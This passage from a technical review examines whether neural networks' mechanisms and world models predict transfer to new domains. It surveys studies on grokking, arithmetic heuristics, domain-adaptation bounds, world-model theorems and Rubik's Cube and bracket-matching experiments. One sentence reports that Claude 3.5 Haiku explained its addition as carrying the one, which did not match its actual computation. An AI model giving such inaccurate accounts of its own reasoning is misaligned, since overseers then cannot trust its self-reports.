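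He and colleagues then taught them 2,000 new facts, again singly. The networks could often answer at once when a question used the new fact in its first step, but when it used the new fact in its second step, they found the intermediate entity and not the answer. In the example, a network that had just learned whom Barack married could give his wife's date of birth, but a network that had learned of the marriage earlier and had just learned Michelle's date of birth could not.

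Two comparisons in the same study show that grokking is a poor sign of deep understanding. Some networks grokked, with the typical delayed rise in test accuracy, but did not recover the intermediate entity. They later memorised the new facts without learning to combine them with old ones. Other networks, trained on many more two-step examples, developed the usual mechanism without grokking, in about 300,000 training steps instead of a million. They transferred as well as networks that developed it through grokking. All of these networks reuse the same layers several times, and He and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to ordinary transformers, which struggle to combine separately learned facts in this way.

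### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models do it (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J). In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most correct answers to short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

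Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third.

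Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type should help with fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The remaining accuracy came partly from other rules that supported the same answers. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

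Nikankin and colleagues studied copies of Pythia saved throughout its training and found that the rules built up gradually. They saw no sign of a different mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and nothing like the takeover in grokking. They also cite other researchers' finding that a network trained on Othello uses many heuristics to predict legal moves.

Like the heuristics, the rotation method adds up several weak signals, since no single circle clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The two methods differ in how many problems each part covers, which can be a matter of degree. Each circle works for all 12,769 sums, whereas a heuristic neuron covers only some problems and may fail to respond even to those.

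Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found approximate and exact computations side by side. To add 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Only one number of about the right size ends in 5, so together the paths give 95. The exact path is a form of modular addition, with a modulus of 10 instead of 113. If the rough path went wrong while the exact one worked, the answer should be off by a multiple of ten. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described the school method of carrying the one instead.

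Researchers can also mistake an orderly mechanism for a disorderly one by describing it in the wrong terms, as they did with the Othello board. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used almost every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looks orderly when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 then only requires adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. The network had reduced multiplication to addition. Some of the language models' heuristics could also seem disorderly only because Nikankin and colleagues sorted them into types that people find easy to recognise, a limit they acknowledge.

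### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to describe mixtures of shallow and deep understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | One feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the language or wording |
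| State of the world | Features that belong together as a matter of fact | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts, through a compact mechanism that replaces memorised cases | Rotation in place of a table of sums |

Each tier builds on the one before it. The mechanisms below all three involve no understanding. They include reciting training text, counting which words follow which, and using shallow correlations.

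Their main claim about coexistence is that higher mechanisms don't replace lower ones. A language model can recite one answer, derive another, and use both kinds of mechanism on a third. They therefore think the question should be which mechanisms handle a particular task, not which tier language models as a class have reached. For instance, a neuron that responds to arithmetic results between 150 and 180 connects 226 − 68 with 200 − 40, which is a step towards a concept of size. But a collection of such neurons falls short of a principle of subtraction.

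The tiers classify mechanisms well but don't predict how far a mechanism transfers. The networks that combined facts had a compact mechanism resembling the principled tier, but it still failed when the second step involved new facts.

### Why patchworks are common

On Freeborn's account, a system can understand a subject without having a complete theory of it. The system has systematic understanding of some property if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable "bridge principles" link that model to the subject, and if the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it passes his compression test and allows predictions well above chance. He argues that many deep learning systems partly meet these criteria, but that their understanding falls short of the scientific ideal.

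He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which has three parts. The system's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. The system doesn't explicitly reduce what it knows to something more basic. And its competence is spread over fragments that each work locally and share few principles. This would explain why the same system can outperform experts on one task and fail an easier one.

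Freeborn's later paper, *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives three reasons to expect patchworks. They are *available*, because large networks can fit data in many ways and can even memorise random labels. They are easy to *discover*, because training makes small adjustments that can fix one region of the inputs at a time. And they are *stable*, because once a patchwork gets every training example right, reorganising it can't reduce the training error.

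Freeborn argues that unified understanding arises when something counteracts these forces. In modular addition, weight decay kept pushing the network towards a simpler solution, and the task had a simple regularity that the network could represent. He suggests more tentatively that giving each number its own symbol also helped. He concludes that adding parameters alone won't fix fragmentation.

The experiments support parts of this account better than others. The symbols don't explain why language models learned heuristics. Freeborn suggests that splitting numbers into pieces contributed, but the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also had a single symbol for each whole number, up to a limit. Developers commonly use weight decay for language models too, so the relevant difference may be that arithmetic is a tiny part of what those models learn. The account should also give more weight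 to the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on enough sums learned modular addition without test performance lagging behind training performance, and extra two-step examples had a similar effect on the networks that combined facts.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a related idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if it encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if it ties together things that should vary independently. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and giving its colour as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained networks of the same design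 in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures.

The Picbreeder network and the conventionally trained network drew nearly identical skulls but differed internally. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave a recognisable skull. In the conventionally trained network, such changes mostly distorted the picture. Measuring the accuracy of the picture can't reveal this difference, because each network has only one picture to draw.

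This is more direct evidence of fracture than Freeborn has, but it comes from an unusual setting. People had selected the Picbreeder pictures through a long series of variations, which may have favoured networks whose parts vary sensibly. The experiment also involved only a few pictures, whereas large models train on far more varied data. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture harms generalisation and later learning in large models, but their experiment doesn't test this.

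### Does one success predict the next?

Success on one case is evidence about all the other cases in a domain if one mechanism handles them all, but it may be evidence about very little if a patchwork of mechanisms does. Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who uses it for a theory whose parts don't support each other.

A correct answer is stronger evidence of transfer when a system uses one mechanism than when it uses many. Suppose a system uses one mechanism throughout a target domain, and there is an even chance that the mechanism works there. One correct answer that the system couldn't have guessed is enough to show that it does. Now suppose the system has a separate piece for each case, and every possible share of working pieces is equally likely. One correct answer raises the probability that the next will be correct from 1/2 to only 2/3, and ten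 in a row raise it to 11/12.

Even that figure holds only if the tester draws all the cases at random from the same pool. A tester who asked the fact-combining networks ten questions with a new fact in the first step might see ten correct answers and still not know that the networks fail when the new fact comes second. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the failure. To find it, the tester would have to guess where one piece ends and another begins, and choose cases on both sides.

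One reply is that patchiness can't rule out understanding, because human understanding is patchy too. Most people who had memorised the fortress story didn't use it on the tumour problem until someone hinted that it might help. People also combine rough and exact methods, as when someone notices that 36 + 59 must be a little under 100 before working it out.

This is a good answer to the claim that a patchwork can't understand at all, and Freeborn's account allows for it by treating understanding as a matter of degree. But the answer is less reassuring about transfer. Teachers know from experience where people tend to have gaps, so they can usually assume that a student who solves differential equations can add two three-digit numbers. They would also need to test a language model on the addition.

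## Must a system that transfers widely have a world model?

If only systems with a world model transferred widely, a tester could ask fewer questions, because wide transfer would show that a system has one. Theorems about domain adaptation give conditions under which a rule learned in one domain works in another, and they don't involve world models. Theorems about agents assume success in a great many situations and derive a world model from it.

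### When a rule from one domain works in another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied rules that sort inputs into two classes. They treat a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a way of labelling them. Apart from a correction for limited data, their bound on the target error of a rule $h$ is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

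Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target inputs that the rule $h$ gets wrong. The middle term is the distance between the domains. Any two rules available to the learner disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and the distance is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. It can be measured without labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error (source plus target) that any single available rule achieves.

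The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule, the one that achieves $\lambda$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus the distance. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

In the earlier bird example, the background rule is wrong on 5% of source photographs and the body rule on 10%. Suppose these are the only rules available. The background rule is wrong on 7% of photographs at a nearby site and 50% at a distant one. The two rules disagree on 14% of photographs in the source, 15.6% at the nearby site and 50% at the distant one.

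| | Nearby site | Distant site |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the source | 0.016 | 0.36 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Background rule: bound on error | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Background rule: actual error | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Body rule: bound on error | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Body rule: actual error | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bound guarantees that the background rule's error rate at the nearby site is at most 19%. The actual rate is 7%, lower than the body rule's. A system with this rule transfers well even though it contains nothing about birds. Good transfer to a near domain therefore does not require a model of the process that generates the data.

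The bound also gives the body rule a worse guarantee than the background rule at both sites, although the body rule's error never changes. The bound depends on a rule only through its source error, so it can't show whether the rule will stay accurate at a new site, and a high bound doesn't mean that transfer will fail.

Measuring $\lambda$, the best joint error, usually takes some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. A small distance between the domains doesn't show that $\lambda$ is small. Some methods train a network to represent the two domains so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which $\lambda$ was much higher with such a network's features than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. In the worst case, the network might represent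 the source's water birds like the target's land birds, and the source's land birds like the target's water birds. The distance would then be zero, but any rule that classified the birds correctly in one domain would misclassify them in the other.

For large networks, the bound is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. The correction for limited data grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled examples from each domain, the correction adds about 0.2 to the bound at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension in the millions, the same sample would give a bound far above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

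### Every good regulator

The claim that success requires a model is older than modern neural networks. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that copes with disturbances, as an airport control tower copes with snow and emergencies. The regulator's action $r$ and the state $s$ of the rest of the system together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

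In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by using the action with the more common outcome more often. The simplest optimal regulator uses just one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$. This function is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

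Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title. They conceded that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also points out that the function from states to actions may be trivial. A river gate that always stays shut keeps the flow below it at zero, whatever happens upstream. It is an optimal regulator, but its "model" of the river assigns the same action to every state. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model can still be trivial, and it depends partly on how an observer describes the system.

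Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider the theorem's original premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Training a neural network, for example, usually reduces prediction error or increases reward rather than minimizing the entropy of outcomes, and it rarely reaches the best possible value. It also doesn't produce the simplest network that could perform the task. Even the network that learned modular addition did some extra computation that made its answers slightly worse. The theorem also assumes that the states keep the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover a move to a new domain.

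### From adaptation to a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved a result that does concern new domains. Their agent observes some facts, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$, where a policy is a rule for choosing decisions:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^*] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

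A causal model has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes' values. It must also correctly predict the effects of interventions, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value. To predict these effects, one replaces that variable's probabilities with the chosen value and leaves the other variables' conditional probabilities unchanged.

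The shifts in the theorem are interventions of this general kind. They can fix a variable, move it by a constant, reverse a yes-or-no value, or be random mixtures of such changes. The agent receives a description of the shift but no practice in the new domain. If the agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions are enough to identify the causal model for every variable that influences the payoff, including those it never observes.

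The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Richens and Everitt mention a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a new treatment, and the following numbers are an invented illustration. Discharging a patient is worth 1 if the infection has cleared and −1 if it hasn't, and keeping the patient is worth 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the infection clears when everyone gets a certain drug. The doctor must choose one policy for a ward where a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of patients got the drug and the rest are certainly still infected. She can't tell which patients are which, so the expected value of a discharge is

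$$q(2p - 1) - (1 - q) = 2pq - 1.$$

An ideal doctor starts discharging patients when $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. If she switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ is 0.8. Similar questions about patients who didn't get the drug might give 0.3, and the difference is the drug's effect. The effect might not be clear from hospital records alone, since doctors may have given the drug mainly to patients with mild cases. The full proof uses such switches for one variable after another, working back from those that affect the payoff directly.

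A doctor whose regret can be as high as 0.05 may switch a little early or late, so we can infer from her decisions only that $p$ is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. That error can hide weak causal links, and it would hide the effect of a drug that raised the chance of recovery by one percentage point. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

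The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for classification but not for most control tasks, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to control tasks too. The proof also excludes tasks in which one policy is best in every domain, and a few finely tuned environments where a variable affects the payoff without ever changing the best decision.

The theorem limits what any learning algorithm can transfer. Data on how often features and labels occur together are usually compatible with either one causing the other. An algorithm with only such data can't guarantee low regret under all shifts without further assumptions, however well it performs in the source domain. Unlabelled examples from the target domain can sometimes show which causes which.

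### From goals to a model of the environment

An agent can also face new goals in an unchanged environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues asked in *General agents contain world models* (2025) whether an agent could pursue many goals without learning a world model.

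Their agent always sees the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1 - \delta)$ times the best possible. The model to recover is the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. It includes how the state changes, which the Othello probes did not look for.

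For example, suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. Its goal is to press one of two buttons and then push the closed door 100 times. It succeeds if it presses the left button and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses the right button and the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot has to choose a button before it sees any result, so its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. As $k$ increases from 0, an ideal robot switches from the right button to the left at $k = 70$, so an observer can infer the 70% without ever seeing it push the door.

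The general bound on the error of the recovered probability $\hat P$ is

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each push adds two sub-goals (getting into position and achieving the push's result), and the button adds one, so a goal that takes 100 pushes has depth 201.

| Pushes | Depth | No failures beyond the unavoidable | $\delta$ = 50% | $\delta$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
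| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that fails often at very long goals can therefore reveal more than a perfect agent that pursues only short ones. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. These are absolute errors, so an agent may still have no useful information about an event that happens once in a thousand tries.

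Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step. To open the door in the next step, a robot only has to know that pushing works better than pulling, not how often pushing works.

They tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data managed longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goals' depth. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, in which case the theorem gives no useful guarantee. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim beyond the fully observed environments of the original proof.

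The proof's goals are unusual, however. Choosing between "at most 70 times" and "more than 70 times" is close to answering a question about the probability itself, so the answers unsurprisingly contain that probability. A robot that reliably fetches objects from behind the door by pushing until it opens might have no policy for such a goal. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, but a system can succeed at many ordinary errands and still fail at these goals.

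Adapting to new domains takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same domain. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together, one of which causes the other. A model that gives the probability of each next pair of values is enough to plan for any goal, but it usually doesn't show which variable is the cause. An agent needs to know this once someone intervenes on either variable.

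### Applying the theorems to real systems

No benchmark tests anything close to the range of shifts that the 2024 theorem assumes. With ten yes-or-no variables, an intervention can leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it, which gives over a million combinations, not counting mixtures. A system that succeeds in five or even fifty target domains has been tested on very few of them.

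A fixed rule can do well across a narrower range of shifts. If only the background of the bird photographs shifts, the body rule is right 90% of the time at every site, so its regret never exceeds 10 percentage points. A system can apply this rule without a model of how habitats, birds and photographs are related. The rule would fail if a new camera blurred the birds' bodies, but a test that varied only backgrounds would not reveal this.

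The guarantees also require limited regret or failure in every case, while benchmarks usually report averages. The Manhattan model trained on random walks completed 97% of its routes under the heaviest detours, but it could still have failed on every route to some destinations. The 20-state experiment suggests that a good average can be enough in a small environment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

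Even when the theorem's premises hold, the system may not use the model that can be recovered from it. Suppose a table lists the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from it by the method used for the door, even though the table does no computation with them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Their method may also need a hundred questions to recover one probability, whereas a probe can decode the state from a network's activity on a single input. A system could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it.

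Researchers therefore still need to intervene on a network's activity to show that the network uses a world model. Richens and colleagues object that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because anyone who expects sensible behaviour after an intervention has almost assumed a causal model already. The objection applies to anyone who assumes the network will behave sensibly, but the Othello experiments tested whether it did, and the network could have failed.

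If a system transfers to only some domains, the theorems support a more limited conclusion. Richens and Everitt expect that one can still recover some causal knowledge from an agent that is robust to fewer shifts. For example, a system that correctly predicts how far an object falls for every value of $g$ it receives must contain information about how distance depends on $g$, because anyone can work out that relationship from its answers. But those answers aren't evidence that it can predict how a pendulum moves.

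The evidence is weaker still if the system trains in each target domain before the test. The theorem then implies only that the source and target data together contain the causal information, and the target data may have supplied all of it.

Under the theorem, a system that fails to learn a causal model will have substantial regret under some shift in the assumed range. But the theorem doesn't identify the shift, which may never occur where people use the system. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately, although other researchers found that it hadn't improved understanding of the underlying biochemical processes. That is consistent with the theorem, because predicting protein shapes accurately is a much weaker achievement than keeping regret low under every intervention on the folding process.

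## Which tests of understanding predict transfer?

A tester can't try every shift, so it would help to predict transfer from a measurement made in the source domain. Developers already have one such measurement, the system's accuracy on ordinary test data, so a test of understanding helps only if it predicts transfer better than that accuracy does. Few studies make this comparison. The inductive bias scores did not reliably track transfer between Othello tasks, and the study of grokked networks and subtraction changed too many other things to isolate the effect of grokking.

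### How far plain accuracy goes

The strongest case for plain accuracy comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on held-out data from the source domain and on data from a shifted target domain. The targets included newly collected versions of standard image collections, satellite photographs from later years, and pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. On most of these shifts, one accuracy almost determined the other:

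$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S) + b.$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the source and target accuracies, $m$ and $b$ are constants for each pair of domains, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, if $m = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% source accuracy would score about 78% in the target domain, and one with 95% would score about 87%.

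The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet and 0.984 for the satellite photographs. Models stayed on the line when their size, training time or amount of training data changed. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are close to the LOOK-UP table because they label a picture by finding the most similar stored ones, lay on the same line as deep networks. On these shifts, source accuracy predicted target accuracy so well that knowing how a model reached its answers would have added little to the forecast.

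*Data Curation Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to tabular data, explains that one can fit the line to models tested in both domains, then predict a new model's target score from its source score. This requires labelled target data for the first models, and the new model has to lie on the same line. With the wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, for which the $R^2$ was only 0.54.

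### Equal scores, different transfer

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy did not hold for images of breast tissue, where a model has to decide whether a sample contains a tumour. The target samples came from a hospital that was not in the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The large differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Similarly, the copies of BERT scored about the same on the ordinary language test but differed widely on HANS.

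These findings are compatible. A line fitted to models whose source accuracy varies widely can have a high $R^2$, but it gives the same forecast for every model with 95% source accuracy. That forecast is good for the new version of ImageNet, where such models differ little in accuracy, and nearly useless for the new hospital. A model's source accuracy doesn't show which of these situations it will face.

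Higher source accuracy can even go with lower accuracy after transfer. In the bird example, a network that switched from the body rule to the background rule would raise its source accuracy from 90% to 95% and lower its accuracy at the distant site from 90% to 50%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer, can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. Shortcut features can also contribute. The paper's proof covers linear classifiers.

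### Telling apart models that all score 99%

A test of understanding is most useful for predicting transfer when models have equal source accuracy. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. In the training data, the valid strings were properly nested, and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each type.

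All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Sixty-six networks accepted all of these strings, as they would if they only counted brackets, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as they would if they checked nesting. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have been right on only about 75% of the source data, so these networks must have used something else there and switched to the first bracket on unfamiliar strings.

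Li and colleagues examined each network's attention heads, using only source data, to predict which rule the network would follow. At the end of a string, some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the misordered strings. The next table compares this predictor with others on networks held out from the fitting. Each score is the probability that the predictor ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

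| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. When networks with the same settings had already been tested, their results gave the best forecast for new networks, without looking inside them. With unfamiliar settings, forecasting from the settings was little better than guessing, but the internal measures still helped. General statistics not designed to detect nesting predicted as well as the heads did, so the heads' success at prediction doesn't show that they measured how well a network understood nesting.

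Li and colleagues also argue that an internal pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. Removing the attention patterns made some networks follow nesting more often when heads were classified by their behaviour on the new strings, but tended to make networks follow nesting less when heads were classified on source data, as they were for the forecasts. Better support comes from 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, where removing a type of head that predicted the rule with a score of 0.76 had almost no effect.

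### Probing a Rubik's Cube solver

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a better world model leads to a larger gain from later training. The networks receive the colours of a scrambled Rubik's Cube and output moves to solve it. The experiments use the standard cube, with 54 coloured squares, and a smaller one with 24.

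Before teaching networks to solve cubes, Gupta and colleagues varied how much the networks were trained to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves. This training ranged from none to five passes over a large pool of data, which gave 41 networks for each cube. They then fine-tuned all the networks for a cube in the same way on the shortest solutions, and applied the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded every attempt that solved the cube. To measure the world model, they used linear probes to read the colour of each square and averaged the probes' accuracy over the last four layers.

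On the small cube, the network without practice solved about 0.01% of test cubes both before and after reinforcement learning, while the network with the most practice went from 12.9% to 37.7%. Across all 41 networks, probe accuracy correlated with the gain at 0.80 on the small cube but only 0.35 on the standard one. When Gupta and colleagues left out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. One of their reasons for excluding these networks was that, on the small cube, they solved so few cubes that there was almost nothing to reward. But anyone using probe accuracy to forecast the gain would have needed to know the cutoff in advance.

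The paper doesn't compare the probe with plain accuracy, but its tables for the small cube allow it. Accuracy after fine-tuning correlates with the later gain at 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the probe. The probe's rank correlation is higher (0.96), so part of its disadvantage is that its relation to the gain is curved. Still, plain accuracy leaves almost none of the variation in the gain for the probe to explain. On the standard cube, probe accuracy and task accuracy before reinforcement learning are so closely correlated (0.96) that the study can hardly separate them. The networks differed only in how much they had practiced, so everything that practice improves rose together.

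A comparison by Gupta and colleagues gives better evidence that the world model itself helps. They trained some networks to predict only the moves and others to predict both the moves and the resulting colours, using the same solutions for both groups. On the standard cube, the first group solved 14.7% of test cubes before reinforcement learning and 16.9% after it, while the second group solved 25.7% before and 29.6% after. Intervening on the represented colours also changed the moves as intended more often in the second group. Training networks to predict the colours therefore made them better solvers, which is a different finding from a probe being able to forecast gains. All of these results concern transfer within one puzzle, since the rules of the cube never changed.

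### Training a network to predict its own next state

Transformers can access the whole sequence, so they don't normally need a compact summary of the current situation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) changed the training to encourage one. They added a small second network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token, and trained the two together. They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction are both perfect, the internal state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future.

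They trained four models on the random walks through Manhattan from Vafa and colleagues' earlier study. One model learned only to predict the next token, two (MTP and JTP) also learned to predict tokens further ahead, and the fourth used next-latent prediction. All four chose a legal next turn 100% of the time. In the table, compression is the score from the same-state test, and effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the internal state varies.

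| Training | Compression | Effective dimension | Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| Next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction was best or equal best on every measure, but the compression score was a poor predictor of how well a model handles detours. JTP had half the compression score of the next-token model and handled detours slightly better. MTP had almost the same score as the next-token model and handled detours as well as next-latent prediction did. The effective dimension separated the two better models from the two worse ones, but four models are too few to rely on.

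The new objective also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model trained only on next tokens solved 33.1% of new problems. The model with next-latent prediction solved 54.8% when it predicted one state ahead and 58.7% when it predicted eight. MTP solved 39.2% when it predicted one extra token and 57.3% with eight, so most of the advantage over MTP disappeared at the longer range.

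Next-latent prediction had little benefit when models were trained on natural language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text and averaged their accuracy over eight tests. The standard model scored 58.8%, and the two versions with next-latent prediction scored 58.8% and 59.2%. Both versions were slightly worse than the standard model at predicting held-out web text. A more compact state clearly helped in small worlds with simple rules, but these results don't establish that it helps a language model.

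### Several predictors, the same language models

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares predictors of fine-tuning performance on 50 variants of a language model with a billion parameters. The variants differed in their pretraining data and in what they were trained to predict. The researchers fine-tuned each variant on common-sense reasoning, questions about supplied documents, and questions it had to answer from memory. For all 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked which predictors correctly indicated the variant that did better after fine-tuning.

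The usual measure during pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Choosing the variant with lower perplexity was right only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, so the variant with higher perplexity was usually the better choice. One likely reason is that some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, which could raise their perplexity without making them worse starting points for fine-tuning.

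Accuracy on the target task before fine-tuning was not a reliable predictor either. When the variants answered questions from memory, with five examples in the prompt, the higher-scoring variant in a pair was also the better one after fine-tuning on the same kind of question only 47% of the time. Scores on the questions about documents were the best predictor, at 70% to 77% across the three tasks. Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to combine five predictors, and it was correct for about 75% of pairs.

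Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied models that learn mathematics in two stages, first by fine-tuning on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Accuracy after the first stage was often a misleading guide to results after the second. For one model, eight passes over the same solutions gave better accuracy than two before reinforcement learning, but a worse result after it.

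A better predictor was Pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on 40% of its attempts. The first is more accurate on a single attempt (50% against 40%), but its Pass@64 is still 50%, while the second's is nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so the second model has more to gain.

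Kang and colleagues scored how well each predictor ranked the final results, with 1 being a perfect ranking. They varied either how much the models trained on one dataset or which solutions the models trained on. Held-out loss, the error on solutions kept out of the training data, is comparable only within one dataset.

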